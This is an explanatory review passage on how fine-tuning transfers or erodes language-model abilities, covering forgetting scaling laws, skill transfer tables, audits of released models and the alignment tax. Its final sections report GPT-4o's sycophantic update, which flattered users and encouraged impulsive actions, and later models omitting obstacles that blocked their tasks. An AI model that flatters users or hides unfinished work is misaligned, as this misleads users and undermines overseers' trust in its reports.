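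Pretraining only on jets from ordinary quarks and gluons left the balance almost unchanged. The varied set was also more similar to the target data, so Uslu and colleagues can't tell whether variety or similarity caused the difference. The benefit of varied pretraining grew with model size, as it did for Python but not for heart recordings. The exponents apparently have to be measured separately for each kind of data and each pretraining method.

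### Scarce or plentiful target data

On Python, pretraining helped most when target data were scarce, whereas in EEG-Arena, the benchmark of brain-signal models, its benefit grew with the number of labels. The units may account for some of the difference. Hernandez and colleagues report how many times over pretraining multiplies the data, and Chen and colleagues report a difference in scores. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network trained from scratch scores 50% with 100 labels, 51% with 1,000, 56% with 3,000 and 64% with 9,000:

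| Labels available | From scratch | Pretraining multiplies the labels by | Pretrained | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 51% | 1 point |
| 3,000 | 56% | 3 | 64% | 8 points |

In this invented case, the multiplier falls while the lead grows, because the from-scratch network learns slowly at first.

Another possible reason is that the Python models kept their pretraining task, predicting the next token, and could already predict some Python before fine-tuning. A brain-signal model needs a new output layer for its labels, and with very few labels it may be unable to use good features, much as Chen and colleagues suggest. The high exponents for heart recordings fit this idea, since those networks also needed new output layers.

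Both explanations are conjecture. Chen and colleagues trained their controls with six shares of the labels, so their results could partly test the first explanation. If a control needs all the labels to match a pretrained model given 25% of them, the multiplier at that point is four. The same calculation at smaller shares would show whether the multiplier falls as labels increase.

The evidence on brain signals is also mixed. *CSBrain*, a 2025 paper on a brain-signal model, reports the opposite pattern. Pretraining was described as most useful where data were scarce and the task was hard, with only modest gains on a dataset of more than 400,000 samples. But *CSBrain* compares different datasets, which also differ in difficulty, whereas EEG-Arena varies the number of labels within each dataset.

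### A formula for forgetting

The formulas for D_T and the transfer gap concern only the target task. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted one for the damage to what a model knew before. They pretrained five language models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. In some runs they used replay, with pretraining data making up between 0.1% and 5% of the mixture. From each of the 1,500 runs they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen target text, then measured its loss on the pretraining data. Their formula for that loss is

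L_pt = L⁰ + A · D^β / ((1 + B · p) · N)^α + E.

L⁰ is the loss on pretraining data before fine-tuning, D is the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights, and p is now the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with D because a model can train for longer on a larger dataset before it starts to overfit, so its weights move further. Forgetting decreases as N grows, perhaps because a larger model has enough capacity to learn new material without losing the old.

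The fitted constants give these increases in pretraining loss after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens:

| Model and target text | No pretraining data mixed in | 1% mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million weights, mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 41 million weights, Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 1.27 billion weights, mathematics problems | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1.27 billion weights, Wikipedia | 0.07 | 0.06 |

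An increase of 1.82 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token falls to about a sixth of its earlier value. Mixing in 1% of pretraining data limits the drop to about 11%. The mathematics problems look very different from the pretraining data, so learning them does more damage and replay prevents more of it. The constant B, which measures the effectiveness of replay, is 9,135 for mathematics and 287 for Wikipedia.

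This 1% can be a small amount of text. In one run with the smallest model, it was about 600,000 tokens by the time the target loss reached its minimum. Bethune and colleagues found that the tokens had to be varied, because in long runs a model overfitted to a small sample it saw repeatedly. Replay hardly affected the target loss, and sometimes lowered it slightly by delaying overfitting when fine-tuning data were scarce.

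The formula never predicts zero forgetting, because E is about 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate, which was higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. Even further training on pure pretraining data would therefore undo some of the benefit of the final, low-rate phase. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that learning rates matter, from models with 6 million weights that learned English to a fixed loss and then Spanish to a fixed loss. They forgot less English when the learning rate was high in pretraining and low in fine-tuning. The forgetting formula includes neither rate, so its constants apply only to similar training recipes.

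### How accurate the forgetting formula is

On average, the forgetting formula's predictions differ from the measured pretraining loss by 0.49%. A simpler formula for the loss on the target text has an error of 0.89%. Both are percentages of the whole loss rather than of the increase, which makes the forgetting formula look more precise than it is. If the pretraining loss is 3, an error of 0.49% is about 0.015. That is less than 1% of an increase of 1.82 but a quarter of an increase of 0.06, so the formula predicts severe forgetting more accurately than mild forgetting.

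To test extrapolation, Bethune and colleagues also fitted the constants using models with up to 334 million weights and up to 3 million fine-tuning tokens, then predicted results for models up to about four times as large with up to ten times as much data. The error rose to 0.83% for forgetting and 2.01% for target loss. This is a good result, but the extrapolation was modest, and many current language models are hundreds of times larger than the largest one tested.

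A fitted formula can also predict the wrong shape of curve. Some earlier scaling laws treat each repetition of a dataset as worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is one half, endless repetition is worth twice the original data, so the predicted loss levels off. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss instead started to rise after too many repetitions. Bethune and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping each run at its lowest target loss, but their formula therefore doesn't cover training past that point.

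### From loss to skills

Developers usually care more about whether a model can still solve problems or answer questions than about its loss on web text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks to see how well a language model's loss predicts its scores. In the simplest case, scores lie on a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss, so developers can use small models to predict the scores of larger ones. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed such a line closely. On others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

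The details of an experiment could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group found an irregular curve, while another group, which used a different number of answer choices, found a clean one. When Lourie and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets, the better one for a reading task depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. Some of the irregularity may come from testing too narrow a range of models. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a clearer trend appeared over a wider range.

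Lourie and colleagues studied pretrained models and didn't test the formulas for transfer or forgetting, but their results make it risky to assume that a model has kept its skills because its pretraining loss rose only slightly. The average loss can also hide a large increase in one area. If mathematics makes up 2% of the pretraining text and the loss on that part alone rises by 0.5, the overall loss rises by only 0.01, which is less than the forgetting formula's typical error.

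## Training on one skill and testing the others

Many researchers test each skill separately because an average score can hide losses. They make several copies of a model, fine-tune each copy on a different skill, and test every copy on all the skills. The results form a transfer table, with a row for each skill trained and a column for each skill tested.

### Reading a transfer table

Each number in this invented table is a change in percentage points from the model before fine-tuning.

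| Trained on | Mathematics score | Code score | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +12 | +4 | −3 |
| Code | −2 | +10 | 0 |
| Translation | −1 | −1 | +8 |

The table's diagonal shows how much each copy improved at the skill it was trained on. Off the diagonal, positive numbers indicate backward transfer and negative numbers indicate forgetting. The effects are asymmetric, since mathematics training raises the code score by 4 points but code training lowers the mathematics score by 2.

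*CARE-RL* (2026) contains a real table of this kind, from RL on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights.

| Trained on | Mathematics score | Chat score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +8.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Chat | −1.9 | +7.2 | +2.0 |
| Following instructions | −0.8 | −1.1 | +9.9 |

Training on chat improved instruction following, but training on instruction following made chat slightly worse. Most of the effects on untrained skills are about one point, so a repeat run might reverse some of them.

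The entries also depend on the starting model. Chat training raised the original model's instruction-following score from 28.7 to 30.7. In another run, chat training came after instruction training and lowered the score from 38.6 to 36.9. By then the model had less room to improve and more instruction-following ability to lose, which fits the theoretical result that backward transfer needs room for improvement.

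In 2020, Pruksachatkun and colleagues used an earlier version of this design to study intermediate-task training, in which a model trains on one task with plentiful data before fine-tuning on the target task. They tried 110 pairs of tasks with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Intermediate tasks that required inference and reasoning tended to help most, but tests of narrower skills did little to explain why particular pairs worked. Their models also trained on the target task, whereas most newer studies test skills the model has not trained on.

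### From mathematics to other abilities

Mathematics is a popular subject for fine-tuning because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether the gains extend to other abilities. They evaluated more than 20 open models on mathematics, on other reasoning (such as science, programming and planning) and on tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage). Their transferability index for a group of tests is

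index = 100 × (average relative gain on the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics),

where a test's relative gain is its change in score divided by its starting score. An index above zero means that the group improved along with mathematics.

All nine SFT models that Huan and colleagues list did worse on the non-reasoning tests than their starting models, while five of the six RL models did better. The models also differed in their training data, so the team ran a controlled comparison on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The SFT versions learned from a larger Qwen model's answers, with or without long written-out reasoning, and the RL version learned from whether its own answers were correct. Each score below is the average of four tests.

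| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning | Non-reasoning index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | – |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | −41 |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 | −250 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | +29 |

RL on mathematics improved all three groups, perhaps because a model trained on its own answers stays closer to its starting point. However, the index exaggerates some differences. The SFT model without long reasoning kept more of its non-reasoning ability than the other SFT model, but it has by far the worst index because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for this model.

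Low starting scores distort the index too. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the RL model's score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, its non-reasoning index falls from 29 to about 5. On ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning, the original model scored 10.7%, and all three fine-tuned models scored between 65% and 70%. The original model probably often failed to answer in the expected form, so much of the gain in "other reasoning" may come from learning to give a usable answer.

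Tests with higher starting scores are more convincing. The instruction-following score was 69.2% before training, 70.0% after RL, and about 42% after either kind of SFT. The programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% after RL and fell to between 21% and 24% after SFT.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that could already follow instructions, on mathematics problems from the same collection. RL improved mathematics in both models, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many other tests. Gemma had less to learn about answering in the right form, which may explain part of the difference. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics but raised Qwen's on some tests of knowledge and planning. The example answers came from another Qwen model, so they probably suited Qwen better.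 Whether mathematics training helps other abilities therefore depends on the model as well as the training method.

### Between mathematics, code and puzzles

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model and an "instruct" model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training the base model on general mathematics problems raised its average score on logic puzzles from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average on programming from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training it on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, lowered the programming average to 29.6%. Training the instruct model on the same game lowered its programming average by only about 2 points.

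Much of the base model's gain on puzzles may also reflect the form of its answers. On one set of logic puzzles, RL on code raised its score from 0.3% to 31.2%, about the level that the instruct model had already reached through ordinary instruction tuning. The instruct model scored 31.5% before any RL and 32.1% after RL on code. Format can also produce apparent losses. When code training lowered the base model's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 56.4% to 50.8%, Li, Pan and colleagues found that the model often wrote answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

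Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried to limit this problem by training until scores levelled off and by repeating the experiment with a 32-billion-weight model. They trained on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains. Logic, table reading and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it) improved substantially only after training on the same domain. They attribute this to pretraining, which covers the first three domains heavily, so RL on almost anything can bring out abilities the model already has.

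Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found more transfer to simulation using largely the same data. RL on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, and RL on mathematics by 5.0. Format could again explain part of these gains, since their 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model started at only about 15% on two of the three simulation tests.

Data from the same domain can also differ in important ways. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model only on harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% instead of 15.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval's programming tasks.

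Many researchers believe that training on code improves reasoning in general. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual explanations, including that code is logically consistent and unambiguous. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* tested the idea by separating standalone code from code mixed with explanations. Standalone code improved programming but did not by itself improve performance on difficult mathematics, and it could compete with mathematics when the training budget was fixed.

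*Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on code from a single range of complexity beat fine-tuning on a mixture of all complexities in 83% of experiments. This is weak evidence if the figure counts every experiment in which at least one range beat the mixture. With five ranges and no real differences between them, at least one would beat the mixture by chance about 83% of the time (five times in six).

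Sometimes the source of the feedback matters more than the subject of the questions. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model guides each token, as in Instella-MoE's repair stage. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that this kind of distillation on code or science questions generally improved mathematics, and that changing the teacher made more difference than changing the subject. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as RL on mathematics problems did. RL on mathematics problems did not improve open-ended tasks, because those improved only when a model scored the answers.

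### Between human languages

*Donors and Recipients* (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune several open models on one task in one language at a time, then tested them on four tasks in 11 languages. The average effect was positive. Transfer was most reliable when the task stayed the same and only the language changed. The size of the effect depended mainly on the language tested: performance in some languages improved after training on many others, while performance in some hardly improved.

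Training on many languages at once can also lower performance on each. In 2020 Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages to a model of fixed size first helped languages with little text, then reduced performance across languages. They called this the curse of multilinguality, and the effect was weaker in larger models. Their experiments tested the mix of languages in pretraining, so they do not show that fine-tuning on one language will harm another.

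### When direction matters

Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, compared collections of baby cry recordings. One task used frozen pretrained audio networks and a simple classifier to separate cries of pain or discomfort from other recordings. Wu scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which accounts for false alarms and missed cases in each class and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

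The largest asymmetry was between the CryClass and donateacry datasets. With the speech network wav2vec2, a classifier trained on CryClass scored 0.786 on donateacry, while one trained on donateacry scored 0.590 on CryClass.

Those two scores come from different test sets, so one test may be harder. Classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset provide a baseline for each test set.

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Difference |
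|---|---|---|---|
| donateacry | 0.571 | 0.786 | +0.215 |
| CryClass | 0.736 | 0.590 | −0.146 |

Training on the other dataset helped in one direction, though not by a statistically significant amount, and hurt in the other. CryClass is larger, and donateacry is so noisy that models trained on it do poorly even on its own test.

Wu uses "negative transfer" to mean that a classifier does worse than one trained on the target dataset. Both classifiers use the same pretrained network, so the comparison has no control trained from scratch. A classifier could therefore show negative transfer in this sense and still get most of its accuracy from pretraining.

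The datasets also had conflicting labels for some identical recordings of cries. Wu found 349 groups of such recordings before removing duplicates, and in 292 of them, the labels differed on whether the baby was hungry. These conflicts correspond to the λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, since no classifier can match both labels for the same recording.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, reduced the differences between datasets by generating eight kinds of exercise from one collection of neuroscience papers. Each fine-tuning run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen kinds, and they estimated how each kind affected accuracy on a kind left out of training. On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average kind of exercise with definitions raised accuracy by 5.3 points on questions that combine several facts. Adding those questions to a mixture lowered accuracy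 on definitions by 1.9 points. The effects in the two directions clearly differed in 14 of 28 pairs, and in 3 of them the effect was positive in one direction and negative in the other.

Training on critiques of research methods especially hurt accuracy on questions that require combining facts. Leaving out the critiques and two other kinds of exercise raised that accuracy from 22% to about 34%, but because the budget was fixed, it also left room for more examples of the remaining kinds. An automatic rule scored answers by their similarity to reference answers, so some of the effects may reflect the style of the answers.

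### What predicts transfer

Similarity between the training data and the test is a poor predictor of whether training will help or hurt. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on skill A helps skill B while training on B hurts A. Siboni and Rostami compared training mixtures chosen by text similarity with mixtures chosen by the measured effects of training. The mixtures chosen by similarity scored 3 to 10 points lower on critiques and on questions that combine facts.

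Gradient alignment has the same limitation, because g_A · g_B equals g_B · g_A. In theory, a single small training step on A should change the loss on B as much as the same size step on B, from the same weights, changes the loss on A. Asymmetry can arise over many steps, or because the same change in loss affects one test's accuracy more than another's. Still, Yang and colleagues found that gradient alignment roughly matched their transfer table. Gradients from tabular tasks aligned well with those from several other domains, while gradients from mathematics and code did not. Using this information to decide what to train on next gave an average accuracy of 33.9%, compared with 32.1% for a similar method without it. Mathematics and code still improved when training used less of both, which was not expected from the gradients.

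Shared subskills plausibly explain some results. In Li, Pan and colleagues' experiments, for example, training the base model on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised its MATH500 score from 56.4% to 68.4%. But in Siboni and Rostami's study, training on either critiquing research or combining facts hurt the other, even though both require reasoning. Researchers usually identify the shared subskill after seeing the result, so they have rarely tested whether the idea can predict results.

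There is better evidence that a shared answer format helps transfer, but it can make a model seem to have learned more than it has. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), rewards jumped early in training because models had learned the required format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tests reasoning more cleanly, because the original model already formatted its answers correctly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where it scored 83%. After training to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, it scored 82% with SFT alone and 88% with RL. Better formatting is therefore unlikely to explain the gain from RL.

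The most reliable method so far is to measure transfer in a few trial runs. Siboni and Rostami recorded predictions for eight new comparisons before running them. The predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for assuming that the mixture made no difference. The estimated effects were similar in Qwen and Mistral models (a correlation of 0.88). They agreed much less with the effects estimated from a second collection, of abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, which supplied fewer training examples and test questions. The similarity between models seems to conflict with the opposite shifts in Qwen and Gemma, but that comparison was between a base model and an instruction-tuned one, whereas Siboni and Rostami used SFT on models that could already follow instructions.

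### New skills or better use of old ones

A higher score can mean that a model has learned a new skill or that it uses an existing one more often. Similarly, a lower score can mean that a skill is gone or that the model has stopped using it. Repeated sampling provides some evidence. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in N attempts with probability

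1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average accuracy is 25.5%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If RL changes those probabilities to 90% and 0%, average accuracy rises to 45%, but the model can solve only the first problem, however often it tries.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues often found this pattern, especially in mathematics, where accuracy on one attempt rose while the share of problems solved in 1,024 attempts fell. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised accuracy on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. This doesn't prove that the model learned a new skill, because RL could have made a very rare but valid strategy more common.

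They also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, but 16 answers are too few to tell. A strategy that the original model uses in 5% of its answers would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

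## What audits of released models show

Auditors of released models can't choose the training data, as Siboni and Rostami could for each copy of their model, because the developer has already done the training. Instead, they give the same questions to the released model and to the checkpoint it came from. Developers make similar comparisons between a new version of a product and the previous one.

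Audits of released models cover the training that real products go through, at a scale few researchers could afford to repeat. But several parts of the training usually change together, so researchers can seldom tell from an audit why an ability declined. Developers also discard candidates that test badly before release, so audits probably understate how much harm the same kinds of training can do.

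### Counting questions that flip

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, audited almost 30 combinations of model and training. They compared results question by question. They measured forgetting as the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, and backward transfer as the share that changed from wrong to right.

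Average accuracy doesn't show gains and losses separately. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before training and 705 after, it may have gained 5 correct answers and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 95. Harmon and colleagues argue that the difference matters for factual knowledge, because learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

The evaluation used 12 multiple-choice tests covering close to 100 subjects. Most models had to reason in writing and then give the letter of an answer, which a program extracted. Models that had only been pretrained also got a few worked examples to show them the format.

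### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some flips are due to chance, because a model that picks at random may choose the right letter before training and the wrong one afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by assuming that a model either has the knowledge to answer a question or picks at random among k options.

A random guess on a question with k options is wrong k − 1 times out of k, so there should be one lucky correct guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. At accuracy a, the share of wrong answers is 1 − a and the share of lucky guesses is (1 − a)/(k − 1). A model that scores 80% on four-option questions gets 20% wrong, so another 6.7% of its answers were probably lucky guesses and 73.3% were correct without guessing.

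A right-to-wrong flip caused by luck needs a lucky answer before training and a wrong one after. Harmon and colleagues treat these as independent events and multiply their probabilities:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after).

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question flips from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is then 10%. The correction is 0.067 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% in its prose, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The same correction applies to gains, the wrong-to-right flips, except that neither gains nor losses can go below zero.

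The independence assumption is doubtful, because the questions a model can't answer before training are mostly the ones it can't answer afterwards. If a model scores 80% both times and its knowledge hasn't changed, it guesses on 26.7% of the questions. If it guesses afresh each time, it will be right before training and wrong after on 1/4 × 3/4 of those, or 5.0% of all questions. The formula removes only 1.3 points, so the model would appear to have forgotten 3.7% of the answers and learned another 3.7%.

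Real models tend to repeat their wrong answers, so the actual error is probably smaller. It can be roughly checked with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights trained further with RL. The corrected figures were 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% gained, but Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training barely changed the model, so differences of a point or two in their results may be noise.

### Results by training stage

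These are the overall results after the correction, as percentages of all questions. Rows that cover several models show the lowest and highest figures.

| Training stage | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math) | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of general models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1) | 6.7–10.8 | 8.2–11.4 |
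| Instruction tuning of code models (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
| Reasoning training of base models (QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 distillations) | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of instruction-tuned models, small datasets | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of instruction-tuned models, large datasets | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Harmon and colleagues describe most of this forgetting as low to moderate. They contrast it with the severe losses researchers found when they fine-tuned models on one task after another. Luo and colleagues, for example, reported a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. The two sets of results needn't conflict, because commercial training mixtures are usually broader than the data in those experiments, and developers can repeat a run that goes badly.

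The models in the last row of the table differ too much for its range to show much about large datasets in general. OpenThinker2, whose training covered several subjects, forgot 2.9% and gained 5.3%. Two models trained on reasoning about code forgot 14.9% and 17.7%. Harmon and colleagues suggest that narrower data caused the larger losses, but the models also differed in size and in who trained them.

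Larger models usually forgot less. After instruction tuning, the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights lost correct answers to 8.5% of all the questions, and the one with 32 billion lost 6.7%. The gap is wider as a share of the questions each model had answered correctly before tuning, at about 17% and 9%, because the larger model had answered more of them correctly. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite trend among models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Gains from instruction tuning also tended to shrink with size, perhaps because the larger models had fewer wrong answers to correct.

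Harmon and colleagues grouped SFT and RL together because the two seemed to have similar effects. But the models they audited also differed in training data, so the audit can't rule out the differences between SFT and RL that controlled comparisons have found.

### Results by subject

Losses and gains fell in different subjects. These are the figures for instruction tuning of the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights:

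| Subject group | Forgotten (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| Knowledge | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Language | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Logic | 8.4 | 14.6 |
| Liberal arts | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Common sense | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| Science and technology | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Mathematics | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| Overall | 8.2 | 11.0 |

The model gained about 3 points overall but did considerably worse on culture and knowledge. Averages can also hide changes within a subject. In the liberal arts, the net loss was 0.9 points, but more than 12% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

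Reasoning training had a similar but stronger effect. A version of Llama with 8 billion weights, trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, gained correct answers on 35.0% of mathematics questions and 28.9% of logic questions. It lost correct answers on only 3.3% and 4.8% of the questions in those subjects, but on 29.0% of culture questions.

The group names are broader than the tests they cover. "Culture" consists of two short tests, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests because they showed similar trends, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between groups. The evidence that fine-tuning erodes cultural knowledge in general is therefore weak.

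Part of the 19-point gain in mathematics may come from the test procedure rather than the training. Seven of the nine mathematics tests come from MMLU, where the pretrained models had to answer at once while the fine-tuned ones reasoned in writing first, which usually helps with mathematics. In comparisons that start from an instruction-tuned model, both models reason in writing, and reasoning training on small datasets still brought gains of 9% to 12% in mathematics.

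### Lost knowledge or unusable answers

As in the experiments on single skills, some of the apparent forgetting came from the form of the answers. Harmon and colleagues found many such cases when they read individual answers. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, and others replied with a number from the question when asked for a letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, whose overall forgetting was 21.4%, sometimes produced random text in several languages.

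OpenMath2 had the largest loss in the audit, at 28.8%. Its developers had fine-tuned it for mathematics, yet it lost 17.1% of the mathematics questions and gained only 6.9%. By the audit's estimate, it could answer just 30.5% of them before fine-tuning. It seems likelier that the fine-tuned model failed to answer in the right form than that training in mathematics erased more than half of its knowledge of the subject.

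Harmon and colleagues also tested how much the prompt mattered. Qwen2.5-Coder seemed to have forgotten a great deal when they asked it questions in a chat format without worked examples, but much less when they included examples. Getting code in reply to a question is still a failure for the user, even when the answer remains in the weights, but adding a few examples to the prompt is much easier than retraining the model.

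### The alignment tax

OpenAI reported losses of this kind in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a family of models made by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues first trained the models on example answers, then used RL with a reward based on human preferences. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, though both models had 175 billion weights. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3.

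Scores nevertheless fell on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax because it comes from training a model to behave as people want.

Their remedy was a form of replay. During RL, they added updates that raised the probability of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, so that training maximised

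reward − β · (KL divergence from the starting model) + γ · (log-probability of pretraining text).

The last term reduced the declines on all of these tests without making raters like the answers less. With it, the model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Raising β from 0.02 to 2 did not fully reverse the declines on SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with and without each change, so their results are better evidence about the remedy than a comparison of two released models could be.

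### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The alignment tax showed up on standard tests of ability, but OpenAI's pre-release tests missed a change in a model's manner caused by a later update. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, acknowledges that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

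By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. That night its staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model gets before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

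*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account describes several changes made together, including changes involving user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward to RL training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

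Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.20, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.12. With either signal alone, the honest answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering answer wins by 0.04.

| Signals used in training | Honest answer's lead |
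|---|---|
| Main reward only | +0.20 |
| Main reward and first new signal | +0.08 |
| Main reward and second new signal | +0.08 |
| All three | −0.04 |

Someone testing the new signals separately would find that honesty still pays. Only with both of them does training start to favour flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release covered mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

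OpenAI had also tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn more of them will do well in such a trial because it flatters users.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

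Sycophancy may have spread from a few kinds of conversation to others, or the model may have learned it directly in each kind, because people rate answers in all of them. OpenAI doesn't distinguish between the two in its accounts. It gives only an early assessment of what "may have played a part", and doesn't report training a version without the thumbs-up reward. Its explanation is plausible, because OpenAI knows far more than outsiders about what it changed, but it remains a hypothesis.

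### Mixed changes in later versions

OpenAI's more recent reports cover behaviour in much more detail. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits improvements at every stage, from choosing pretraining data to grading answers in RL. If the pretraining data also changed, the comparison is between two differently trained models, not between one model before and after fine-tuning.

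OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that both new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user might believe that a job was finished when it wasn't. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. As with GPT-4o's system prompt, changing the instructions helped without retraining, so the models had not lost the ability to behave better.

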